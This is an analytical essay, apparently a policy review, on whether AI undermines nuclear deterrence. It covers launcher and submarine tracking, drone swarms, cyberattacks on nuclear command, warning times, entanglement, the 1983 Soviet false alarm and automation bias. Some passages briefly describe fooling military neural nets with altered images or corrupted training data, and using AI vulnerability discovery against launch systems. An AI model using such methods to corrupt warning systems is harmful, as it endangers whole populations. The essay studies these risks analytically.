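AI helps more with identification. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably has more data than its analysts can process. It also has plenty of pictures of Chinese launchers to train software on, because China parades them through Beijing. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, compares the method to the phone apps that American car insurers offer their customers. The apps record speed, routes and left turns, which an insurer can use to work out whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Software could similarly learn how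 a missile convoy behaves, although missile crews, unlike these drivers, try to avoid being tracked.

Launchers are rare, which makes them harder to identify than tests of the software might suggest. Suppose that 100 launchers share the roads with 100,000 similar trucks, and that the software classifies 99 per cent of each correctly. It finds 99 launchers but also flags 1,000 trucks, so only 9 per cent of its alarms are real. If a second kind of sensor is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, counting only the vehicles that both flag leaves 98 launchers and 10 trucks, and 91 per cent of the alarms are real. Combining data can therefore make alarms far more reliable without improving either sensor.

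*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that algorithms could also merge data from drones and other sources fast enough to follow launchers in close to real time. But crews move their launchers in short bursts, often at night or under cloud, and hide them in tunnels and under bridges. If several similar trucks leave a tunnel in different directions, the software may be unable to determine which one to follow. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a radar satellite system the United States was then proposing could persistently track China's DF-31 missiles.

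Delay matters because a launcher keeps moving while the attacker examines pictures and the weapon is in flight. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can travel 10 kilometres during a 15-minute missile flight alone. It could be anywhere in a circle whose area grows with the square of the total delay.

| Time spent on analysis | Total delay | Distance travelled | Area to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 minutes | 120 minutes | 80 km | 20,100 km² |
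| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² |
| None | 15 minutes | 10 km | 310 km² |

Roads would restrict the launcher to a small part of each circle, but the proportions would be similar. Faster analysis could shrink the area by a factor of 64. After that, the main limit is the missile's flight time, which faster software can't shorten.

A weapon that could change course would avoid this problem, but Press explains that American nuclear missiles generally don't accept outside guidance, because an enemy might jam or corrupt the signal. They would arrive where the launcher was expected to be. A drone or conventional missile could accept new coordinates but would have to get through air defences. In most unclassified models, according to Winter-Levy, the attacker simply bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. Shrinking that area makes a limited supply of warheads go further. Li had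 doubts about the radar satellites, but he thought the size of the American arsenal alone meant that the DF-31's survival was not guaranteed.

A disarming strike also has to destroy nearly every launcher at once. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.6 per cent. A tracking system that is excellent for conventional war can therefore be inadequate for a nuclear first strike.

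### Drone swarms

A drone swarm could combine several steps in this chain, because the same group of aircraft could find a launcher and attack it. Johnson described four scenarios in his 2020 article but cautioned that armed forces might not be able to carry them out soon.

In the first, a swarm searches for mobile launchers and their supporting command systems, using software to recognise targets and evade defences. In the second, swarms improve the targeting of existing conventional or nuclear missiles, possibly including hypersonic ones. In the third, drones carrying jammers, cyber weapons or missiles attack air defences and early-warning systems to clear the way for a larger strike. In the fourth, underwater, surface and flying drones hunt submarines together.

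Much of the appeal of drones is that they can be used in large numbers. One cheap drone is no threat to an F-35 stealth fighter, but Johnson thinks that hundreds might overwhelm even heavy defences, such as those on China's coast. AI would coordinate more drones than human pilots could, and let them continue if the enemy jammed their links to base.

Swarms could also protect nuclear forces. Johnson suggests that a defender's drones could form a wall against incoming missiles or act as decoys. Whether swarms make a first strike easier therefore depends on whether they help the attacker or the defender more.

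### Why submarines are harder to find

AI can help find launchers because sensors already collect more pictures than people can examine, but sensors often pick up no useful signal from submarines. Seawater blocks radar, so hunters depend mainly on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. The ocean distorts that sound and adds background noise, which is increasing with commercial shipping. Winter-Levy says that nuclear-powered submarines can be so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

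Johnson gives three reasons why underwater drones may not solve the problem of finding submarines. Their sensors might not reliably detect a deeply submerged submarine, their batteries limit how far they can search, and the patrol areas are so large that even many swarms would have a negligible chance of finding one. If each drone could detect a submarine within five kilometres, watching ten million square kilometres of ocean continuously would take about 127,000 drones, not counting those recharging or under repair.

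Chokepoints make the task much easier. Only about 100 of the same drones would be needed to form a line across a strait 1,000 kilometres wide, with each watching ten kilometres. Hunters could also wait outside ports. But after detecting a submarine, they would still have to follow it, which Johnson considered implausible because drones with enough range were too slow. American submarines' routes lead straight into the open ocean, while Russian and Chinese submarines tend to patrol nearer home, where their own navies can protect them.

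Submarine hunters might not need to watch the whole ocean. Johnson cites the British rear admiral John Gower, who thought a fairly even spread of sensors might be enough for a workable search. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of AI-enhanced vessels could eventually expose American missile submarines.

Most recent technical assessments are less alarming. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, improved detection, and only incrementally. He found that none of the technologies posed a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can survive today. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) notes that the technologies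 that threaten submarines can also protect them, for example by detecting drones that try to follow them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years.

If Sanchez is right, AI is an amplifier here too, but the signal it amplifies is weak. Better software can recover a faint signal from noisy data only if the sensors picked it up.

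### What the hider can do

A country can keep its launchers hidden without AI as good as its rival's, by covering roads with netting, building decoys or making its launchers faster. In the earlier example, doubling a launcher's speed would quadruple the area to attack. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that scholars have underestimated mobile missiles by implicitly assuming that crews would operate them badly. He finds that simple operational changes can easily make the missiles survivable today. Even Lieber, whose work with Press emphasises vulnerability, told Inside Science that the North Koreans would have their own countermeasures to whatever the United States developed.

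In a crisis, the side hiding its launchers could also attack the satellites and move the launchers through the resulting gaps in coverage, at the risk of provoking its adversary. An underwater loudspeaker could play recordings of a submarine as a decoy. Hardening is now less useful for silos, but it still works for the deepest command bunkers, some of which are 700 metres underground.

An enemy can also try to deceive the AI itself. Horowitz and colleagues describe how small changes to an image can make a neural network misidentify it with high confidence, and how an enemy can corrupt a system's training data. Press replies that machine learning is good at detecting subtle patterns in noise, and that algorithms will improve with more examples of launchers and submarines. He acknowledges a debate over whether AI will help deception as much as detection, but adds that even sceptics expect states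 to lose confidence that their nuclear forces would survive an attack.

That loss of confidence could be dangerous even if the countermeasures work. Geist and Lohn warned in a RAND study that even a modest improvement in combining data about missiles could substantially undermine a country's sense of security, Government Executive (2018) reported. That country might respond by keeping its launchers on the road or adopting launch on warning, which would increase the danger even if AI never found any of its missiles.

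FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the systems that hunt them as evolving together. A result that holds today may therefore not hold after either side's next improvement. The historical record of what leaders do with an advantage is more reassuring. Ludvik notes that it has always been doubtful whether small nuclear arsenals could survive an attack, and that stronger enemies have considered destroying them. But no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of a first strike has ended in such a strike.

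### Whether advanced AI could defeat a whole deterrent

In *Foreign Affairs*, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked whether AI could end mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other after absorbing an attack. They identify three ways to defeat a second-strike force: destroying all the weapons at once, cutting them off from their commanders, or intercepting the missiles that survive. AI could help with each, but they doubt that it would give an attacker enough confidence to try.

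They argue that nobody can rehearse such an attack. A navy can practise following one submarine, but it can't test a simultaneous strike on every submarine, launcher and silo. Missing one missile submarine could be catastrophic, because it may carry as many as 200 warheads. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

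Missile defence could compensate for a few misses, but it is expensive and decoys are cheap. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. AI could learn to distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data about the decoys, which adversaries have good reason to hide or falsify.

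Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried because he thinks cost rather than physics has made a disarming strike impossible. If AI automated most engineering work, a country with a large lead could afford huge numbers of radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors. He expects the radar satellites to find launchers and, in some conditions, the surface wakes of moving submarines. Satellites with lasers might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. The satellites would reveal submarines' positions only temporarily, so the drones would then have to track them.

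His argument depends heavily on how far costs fall. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which makes defence uneconomic. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, making defence ten times cheaper than attack. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and he forecasts only a tenfold one by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Cheap decoys could still give the advantage back to the retaliating side.

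Pimpale and Sanchez also disagree about satellites, partly because Sanchez's conclusion concerns the near term, while Pimpale imagines a much larger network in the 2030s. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position, arguing that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible but too uncertain to justify the risk. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees "a great deal of hype" in claims that military AI could transform deterrence.

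The case for continued deterrence is strongest if AI improves gradually, because decoys, new routes and quieter submarines take time to introduce. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very rapid advance could outpace these responses, and that forces might become vulnerable for a time, as Soviet submarines did. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, thinks the basis for deterrence remains as long as an attacker can't rule out retaliation. But she warns that a country might wrongly believe AI had made it capable of a disarming strike. Pimpale expects rivals to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning before any such capability exists.

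### AI-assisted cyberattack

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has judged that the near-term cyber threat from AI comes from enhancing existing tactics and techniques. AI can let attackers use these methods more often and at lower cost, which amplifies the threat without introducing new kinds of attack.

A change in quantity can still have a large effect. Suppose that each attempt to enter a network has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. A team with the budget for 100 attempts has a 9.5 per cent chance of getting in at least once. If AI cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth, the same budget covers 1,000 attempts and the team's chance rises to 63 per cent, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

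AI can also put attacks within reach of more people. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether artificial general intelligence would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities. Using AI to improve familiar methods of attack is closer to the second possibility and doesn't require artificial general intelligence.

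A country whose launchers were being hunted could also use cyberattacks, targeting the drones, satellite links or databases that the hunters relied on. Johnson notes that in 2011 malware infected American MQ-1 and MQ-9 drones in the Middle East and was hard to remove. Easier cyberattacks could therefore protect a second-strike force as well as threaten it.

### Why nuclear command is a different target

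The British assessment doesn't show that attackers could disable NC3. Success against ordinary networks is weak evidence about NC3 networks, which nuclear-armed states probably protect better than almost any others. Winter-Levy expects these states to use several separate networks, different software and AI defences. Some parts of NC3 may not use digital technology at all.

Repeated attempts are also less useful against NC3 because each one risks discovery. Suppose each attempt still has a 0.1 per cent chance of success but also a 1 per cent chance of detection, which ends the campaign. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 9 per cent. Detection is also more dangerous for a state than for a criminal, who can move on to another company. A rival that finds the state inside its nuclear command system could interpret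 the intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

AI would increase the danger more by finding flaws that are more useful to attackers, or by helping intruders stay hidden, than by making attacks easier to attempt. Pimpale thinks launch-on-warning systems are unlikely to be hacked outright. But he cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which can discover software vulnerabilities, as a reason to expect attacks that confuse or delay these systems or reduce confidence in them. Defenders can use the same kind of model to find and repair flaws first, and Winter-Levy considers it an open question which side will benefit more.

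Attackers also can't easily find out whether their malware works. Testing it on the real network might look like the start of a first strike, so they would need to test it on a copy. That copy would be only as accurate as their knowledge of a very secret system. AI could help build it, but couldn't supply details the attackers hadn't obtained.

Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack might be most useful for delaying a response while other forces hunted for submarines and launchers. AI would then be amplifying both the cyberattack and the hunt, and both would have to succeed. Even a complete loss of communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may order the commander to fire. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

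## Trends that began without AI

Johnson claims that AI is a manifestation of an older trend because leaders have less time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and because nuclear and conventional forces have become more mixed. Both developments began early in the nuclear age, so it is possible to check how far each had gone before modern AI existed.

### From hours to minutes

Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) compare this flight time with those of later weapons.

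| Weapon | Time from launch to impact |
|---|---|
| Bomber | Hours |
| Land-based intercontinental missile | About 30 minutes |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile | About 15 minutes |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | Perhaps 6 minutes |

Bombers, land-based missiles and submarine-launched missiles did not depend on machine learning. A bomber might take eight hours to reach its target, a land-based missile 30 minutes, and a submarine-launched missile 15 minutes. A hypersonic cruise missile would cut that to six minutes.

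The last few minutes matter most, though, because checking a warning and sending orders take time no matter how fast the missile flies. If a president has less than ten minutes to decide during a 30-minute flight, the other steps take more than 20. A missile from a nearby submarine would land before those steps were complete. Some attacks were therefore too fast for launch on warning decades before hypersonic missiles or modern AI.

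The six-minute figure comes from Rich Moore, a RAND engineer, who was describing the time from launch to impact. Lowther and McGiffin later write that a president may have "at most, six minutes" to decide, but if the whole flight took six minutes, the president would have less. The figure also depends on distance. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound, or roughly 1.5 kilometres a second at high altitude, travels about 540 kilometres in six minutes, so an enemy would have to launch it from close by. At that speed, a flight of 10,000 kilometres would take almost two hours. A hypersonic glide vehicle flying at 20 times the speed of sound would cover the same distance in about 28 minutes, roughly as long as an ordinary ballistic missile takes.

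New missiles leave leaders less time to decide mainly because they are hard to detect. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, expects glide vehicles to be largely invisible to the radars used to detect ballistic missiles, although satellites could detect their launch. The United States seeks to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor, so its leaders might have to wait longer for radar confirmation or decide without it. Most cruise missiles are slower than sound, but they fly low and can take winding routes around radars. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would need more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres, but if a radar first detected it 60 kilometres from its target, only four minutes would remain.

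Experts disagree about how much hypersonic missiles matter. The Aerospace Corporation (2021), an American research organisation, concluded from interviews and published work that experts' positions depended more on their strategic aims towards Russia and China than on technical assessments. In Ukraine, Patriot air defences have intercepted two types of Russian missile associated with hypersonic flight, Kinzhal and Tsirkon, and alarm about another new missile, Oreshnik, soon faded. Cameron Tracy discusses these cases in TNSR's podcast *Beyond the Hype* (2026) and argues that military forecasts give too much weight to extreme scenarios. The interceptions show that defences can stop such missiles, but not that a president would have enough warning of one.

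### Faster conventional combat

AI could reduce the time leaders have during a conventional war to notice that the fighting is getting out of control and find a way to stop it, but it doesn't make any missiles launched later fly faster. Johnson fears that systems working at machine speed will push combat to a pace that commanders can't control or even understand. Loitering munitions are one existing step toward such combat. These drones circle until they detect a target that meets preprogrammed criteria, such as an enemy radar, and then attack it.

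Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaders review a war every six hours and that one strike in 200 accidentally hits nuclear warning equipment. If human staffs organise ten strikes between reviews, the chance of at least one such accident in that time is about 5 per cent. If AI lets them organise 100, the chance is about 39 per cent. The risk per strike is the same, but leaders have fewer opportunities to intervene before an accident happens.

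AI might reduce this danger if it made targeting accurate enough to avoid such equipment, or if it ended the war after fewer strikes. Johnson doesn't measure how much AI has accelerated combat, and he accepts that, for now, wars escalate because of human decisions. He worries about what will happen if people can no longer keep up with the events they are supposed to make decisions about.

### When time pressure creates demand for AI

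Lowther and McGiffin concluded that, because warning times were shorter, the United States may need an AI-based automated response system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would detect an attack and order the response, and unlike the Soviet Perimeter system, it would also assess the attack and choose the matching response. Less than a month later, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that the idea should not be revived.

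Lowther and McGiffin treat the use of AI mostly as a result of other technological change. Missiles shorten the time for a decision, which creates a demand for automation. If the automated system then started a war by mistake, AI would be a direct cause and the missiles an indirect one, since nobody would have installed the system without them.

Short warning times would not force a government to choose AI, however. Lowther and McGiffin describe three alternatives:

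- **Survive the first strike.** The United States could put its land-based missiles on trucks and trains instead of in silos, and wait until after an attack to respond.
- **Strike first.** It could improve its intelligence about enemy preparations and attack if a nuclear strike seemed imminent.
- **Shorten the enemy's warning time too.** It could station missiles near its rivals' borders, in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control.

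The first would remove much of the time pressure, as would relying on submarines and aircraft, which Trinkunas and Lin suggest. A government that kept its silos and automated its response would therefore be making a political choice that the missiles alone would not explain. Governments might also automate for reasons unrelated to flight times, such as making their threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested that possibility by experiment in *Out of the Loop*.

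Lowther and McGiffin write that AI might reduce the problem of shrinking decision time "to a small degree". They point out that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They say their main concern is the shrinking time, not which remedy the United States chooses.

Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, renewed the proposal with two modes. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president the response closest to the one chosen in peacetime. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree about each piece of data, or a person would have to step in. They also call the time problem "nothing new", since the same problem led to the creation of today's NC3. They point out that presidents don't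 take part in the regular nuclear exercises and so would face the decision without practice, a problem that could be fixed without AI.

AI could also add to the time pressure that leads countries to adopt it. The 2019 article lists "weaponized artificial intelligence" among the technologies that make American NC3 too slow, although its detailed examples are mostly missiles. One country's military AI could lead its rival to automate, and the first country could then automate further in response.

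### Commingling since 1948

Aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs are as old as nuclear weapons. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) recounts how, in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the United States announced that it was sending B-29 bombers to Europe. Official press releases called them "atomic-capable" because B-29s had dropped the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but nobody had modified these particular aircraft to carry atomic bombs. In 1962, American intelligence wrongly judged that all the Soviet cruise missiles in Cuba were conventional. The Soviet Union had also sent nuclear warheads for them, so American invasion plans seriously underestimated the island's defences.

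From the mid-1950s, both superpowers deployed short-range ballistic missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The early missiles were too inaccurate for conventional warheads to be of much use. American intelligence estimated the Soviet SS-1B's accuracy at 900 metres, which Acton calculates gave it about a 5 per cent chance of hitting a building the size of the Pentagon. Accuracy improved in the 1970s and 1980s, and by about 1984 the Soviet Union had a dual-use missile with a range of 900 kilometres.

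The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 then interrupted the trend. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. China, which was not a party, built nuclear and conventional versions of its DF-21 missile, and in 2016 it began to field the DF-26, which can carry either type of warhead. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

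This history supports Johnson's premise that commingling did not depend on AI. Better guidance made dual-use missiles practical, and governments chose to buy them. But the trend was not inevitable, because a treaty held back one part of it for about three decades.

### How a conventional attack could start a nuclear crisis

Acton's work on entanglement, his term for commingling, covers more than missiles. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) points out that the American satellites and radars that warn of nuclear attack also trigger defences against conventional missiles. Russian warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites, so the United States might bomb the radars in a conventional war. Some Chinese missile bases oversee both nuclear and conventional brigades, which suggests that the two may share command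 links.

Attacks on such systems could lead to escalation in three ways. First, Russia or China might fear that the United States was about to destroy its nuclear forces. Second, as in Chyba's example of a war over East Asia, the United States might mistake an attack on its satellites for preparation for a nuclear strike. Third, if the United States were losing the satellites and communications it needs to find mobile missiles, its leaders might feel that they had to act before it was too late, even if no one expected a nuclear attack soon. American strategy includes destroying enemy nuclear forces to limit the damage if a war turns nuclear, which requires finding those missiles.

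In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton gives four reasons why the danger is growing, none of which is AI. Non-nuclear weapons have become better at attacking command systems, nuclear forces rely more on dual-use equipment, cost-cutting has left the American system with fewer backups, and war plans increasingly call for attacks on the enemy's command systems.

A new weapon can also give an old system a second role. Russian and Chinese early-warning satellites may have had no role in conventional war. But if the United States deploys conventional glide vehicles that radars can barely detect, those satellites become the best way to spot them, and the United States gains a reason to attack the satellites. This increases commingling even though the satellites have not changed.

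Acton's list dates from 2019, so it can't show that AI is unimportant now. But Wilfred Wan, who directs research on weapons of mass destruction at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, has since made a similar judgement. In *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, he complains that discussion of new technology has focused narrowly on AI in nuclear command, and calls the broader trends behind entanglement "arguably more concerning". One of his examples is Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025, which he says damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers. He thinks AI probably helped train the drones. But the attack affected Russia's nuclear forces because Russia uses the same bombers for nuclear and conventional missions, and it would have done so however the drones found their targets.

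### Cyber intrusions

Non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces predate the Berlin deployment. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, American planners worried that Japanese air defences might stop an atomic attack. Acton (2020) argues in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that cyber operations add three new ways for a state to conclude wrongly that its nuclear forces are under attack.

In a crisis, a state could mistake cyber espionage for an attack, because working out what a piece of malware does can take longer than its leaders have. Even if the malware can only spy, an intruder could use the same security flaw to insert something more destructive. Malware aimed at a conventional network could also spread by accident into a nuclear one. Finally, a state could blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone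 had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the culprits were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

The possibility of a cyberattack can also cause fear even when no intrusion has occurred. A country would probably notice missiles hitting its bases, but it might not detect malware in its command system until it tried to launch and failed. If it believes its rival is very skilled at cyberattacks, it may therefore suspect one without evidence, or blame the rival for an ordinary malfunction.

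None of this requires AI, although AI could change how often it happens. AI could help victims distinguish spying from sabotage by speeding up malware analysis, but it could also make intrusions easier, leaving victims with more cases to investigate. The historical evidence is mixed. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that some scholars have found little sign that cyber capabilities affect conflict between states, but concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a crisis between China and the United States "cannot be dismissed".

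### Three uncertainties about one missile

Johnson's account of a hypersonic attack combines the two trends. Chinese early-warning systems detect a US glide vehicle, and leaders in Beijing face three uncertainties in deciding what it means, all of which could arise without AI.

| Uncertainty | Question | Source | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Is China the target? | The vehicle can turn in flight | Better control, though ordinary guidance can also steer it |
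| Target | What in China will it hit? | The vehicle can turn, and nuclear and conventional targets may be close together or the same | The vehicle might change targets during its flight |
| Warhead | Is it nuclear? | China can't see inside | Little |

AI has its clearest role in the second row. Johnson describes machine-learning systems that could plan a flight within minutes for a person to approve, and then correct the vehicle's course if its target moved. Chinese leaders might correctly predict where the vehicle was going, only for its destination to change. Course correction would also make the vehicle more useful against mobile launchers, which raises *h*, the advantage of striking first.

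AI could also help China detect the vehicle sooner, which Johnson calls a mixed blessing. Suppose the vehicle's target becomes clear only three minutes before impact. If China detects the vehicle ten minutes before impact, its leaders spend seven minutes unsure of the target, but if better software detects it 25 minutes before impact, that period grows to 22 minutes. They could use the extra time to telephone Washington, but if China had adopted launch on warning, they could also launch by mistake during that time.

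Analysts disagree about whether one missile would provoke a nuclear response. In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton describes optimists who think a state would have no reason to retaliate immediately against a small attack, because most of its nuclear forces would survive. Pessimists reply that the state might see a few missiles as the start of a much larger attack. Acton thinks uncertainty before a launch is probably more dangerous, because it can last for weeks and leaders would have time to take steps less drastic than nuclear use, which they are more likely to do. In 1973, for example, the United States went on nuclear alert partly because it mistakenly believed the Soviet Union was sending nuclear warheads to Egypt.

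AI could reduce some of this earlier uncertainty. Satellite images show differences between the older nuclear version of the DF-21 and the conventional versions, and software could learn to recognise these differences. This software would be less useful for the DF-26, because the same missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

### Effects that several technologies share

Trinkunas and Lin's *Introduction* identifies three effects common to emerging technologies: they can encourage pre-emption, make misperception and accidents more likely, and strain leaders' judgement. The strain comes partly from novelty. Because nobody has much experience with a new technology, leaders may trust it too little and ignore a correct warning, or trust it too much and act on a wrong one, a problem related to automation bias. Time pressure adds to the strain. Psychologists have found that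 the errors people make when they rely on mental shortcuts are large and systematic, not small and random as traditional decision theory assumed.

Rival states that don't know what a new technology can do may adopt riskier nuclear doctrines as a precaution. Ballistic missiles presumably created similar uncertainty in the 1950s, so this danger is not specific to AI. It may decline as states gain experience with the technology.

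These shared effects support Johnson's view that AI's strategic effects are not unique, but they don't show that each technology contributes equally or that removing one would make no difference. A hypersonic missile can put pressure on a president by leaving less time to decide, and a faulty AI adviser can do so by supplying false information. A president facing both might not have time to discover that the advice was wrong.

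### What drives the trends now

AI could become the next driver of either of these trends without having started it. The causes of both have already changed over time. Rockets greatly shortened flight times, submarines near the coast shortened them further, and missiles that are hard to detect now threaten to shorten the warning. Better guidance made dual-use missiles practical in the 1970s and 1980s, but China's investment in them and the end of the INF Treaty matter more now.

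This is plausible for decision time. The new missiles are hardly faster than the old ones over intercontinental distances, so further losses of time would have to come mainly from closer launches, poorer warning or faster fighting. AI could contribute to the last two by helping missiles avoid radars and by accelerating combat. It could also give leaders more time by analysing sensor data faster. Johnson's premise that leaders would have lost time without AI is well supported for the past 70 years, but it doesn't predict what will happen over the next ten.

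There is less evidence that AI now drives commingling. Governments use the same satellites, aircraft and missiles for conventional and nuclear war largely because separate ones would cost more. AI does little to change that, but it could make existing commingling more dangerous. In the invented example of six-hourly reviews, faster combat raised the chance of an accident from 5 to 39 per cent only because some strikes hit equipment used for nuclear warning. If that equipment were separate and far from any conventional target, the chance would be close to zero at either speed.

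## Risks that arise from AI itself

AI can interpret an enemy's behaviour and suggest a response, whereas a faster missile only leaves a president less time to decide. The best reason for treating AI as a cause of nuclear danger in its own right is that it can take over judgements that officers and advisers used to make. Keeping nuclear equipment away from conventional targets would not protect a president from bad advice produced this way. However, the two examples of this danger that people cite most often come from the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and neither involved machine learning.

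### The 1983 alarm and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five long-range missiles. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the system gave this report its highest level of confidence, a siren sounded, and a red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, was responsible for alerting the leadership. He thought there was about an even chance that the attack was real, but he had "a funny feeling" in his gut and correctly reported a malfunction.

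Ordinary software can therefore report a nuclear attack with high confidence when there is none. The incident also shows that a country could lose the benefit of human common sense by handing the judgement to a machine. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, which Oko could not take into account. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had passed the warning on, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

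Oko had already automated part of the judgement. Its sensors detected a flash, but its screen displayed an interpretation of it. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a screen showing only "flash" would have reduced the temptation to trust the machine, although the officer would have needed time to work out what the flash meant.

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. In most accounts, officials would switch it on during a crisis, and a network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would then watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the system detected one, it would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If nobody ordered it to stop within a set period, between about 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. They could then fire rockets that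 would fly over the country transmitting launch codes to the missile silos. Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic the system was, and some say it never entered service.

Former officers said that Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow anyway. Its secrecy supports this account, since the Soviet Union would have had no reason to hide a system meant to frighten the United States. Perimeter is therefore poor evidence that automation always makes nuclear war more likely. It could have reduced the pressure to launch on warning while adding a risk that faulty sensors and a broken communications link would give a few officers in a bunker the power to start a war.

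### How learned systems fail

AI is a distinct cause of danger only if systems that learn from data fail in new ways or take over more judgement than Oko and Perimeter did. One difficulty is finding suitable training data. Missile tests provide real examples of launches, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles. But no country has suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to simulate one. A simulation contains only what its designers thought of, and they could easily leave out an event like sunlight reflecting off clouds, the usual explanation for the 1983 alarm.

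Recognising that an enemy is about to attack is harder still. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a country preparing to strike first may look much like one that fears a strike and is preparing to launch its own missiles in time. A learned system could at best report that the enemy was doing something unusual. Rule-based software has a similar problem, since the analysts who write its rules don't know what the signs of an attack would be either, but they can read the rules and look for gaps.

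Deceptive signals and corrupted training data could hide a real attack from a warning system that uses machine learning, just as they could hide a launcher from surveillance software. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the opposite danger, that a third party could start a war between two of its enemies by hacking an automated system. Decoys and jammers also worked against older sensors, but corrupted training data is a newer problem because the sabotage happens before the system enters service, and testers may miss it if it affects only rare inputs.

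Shanahan, a retired American general, is more concerned about errors that spread from one system to another. Suppose one program identifies vehicles in satellite pictures, a second summarises their movements, a third compares these with intercepted messages, a fourth estimates the enemy's intentions and a fifth drafts options for a commander. If each program is right 98 per cent of the time and any error carries through to the end, the options will rest on a mistake about 10 per cent of the time. A chain of human analysts could be just as error-prone, but a puzzled analyst can ask a colleague where a claim came from. Shanahan also warns that several AI models working together may behave in ways nobody predicted from testing each one separately.

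### Automation bias

Human supervision is the usual safeguard against these failures, but it works only if people are prepared to overrule the machine. In flight-simulator experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than participants without one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its recommendations when these contradicted their training and other completely reliable information.

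Automation bias has already killed people in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft that their system had misidentified. People made the final decision both times, but Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

More accurate software can even make the overall result worse. In the earlier invented example, AI cuts a warning system's false alarms from ten in a decade to two. If wary officers caught 95 per cent of the old system's false alarms, one reached the president every two decades on average. If officers trust the new system and catch only half of its false alarms, one reaches the president every decade, which is twice the old rate.

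Automation bias occurred without modern AI in both the flight simulators and the Patriot crews' system. Learned systems could make it worse because they can do many more tasks well enough for people to stop checking. They could also make it worse when they can't explain an answer, because an officer who doubts it has less reasoning to examine.

### Trust and performance over time

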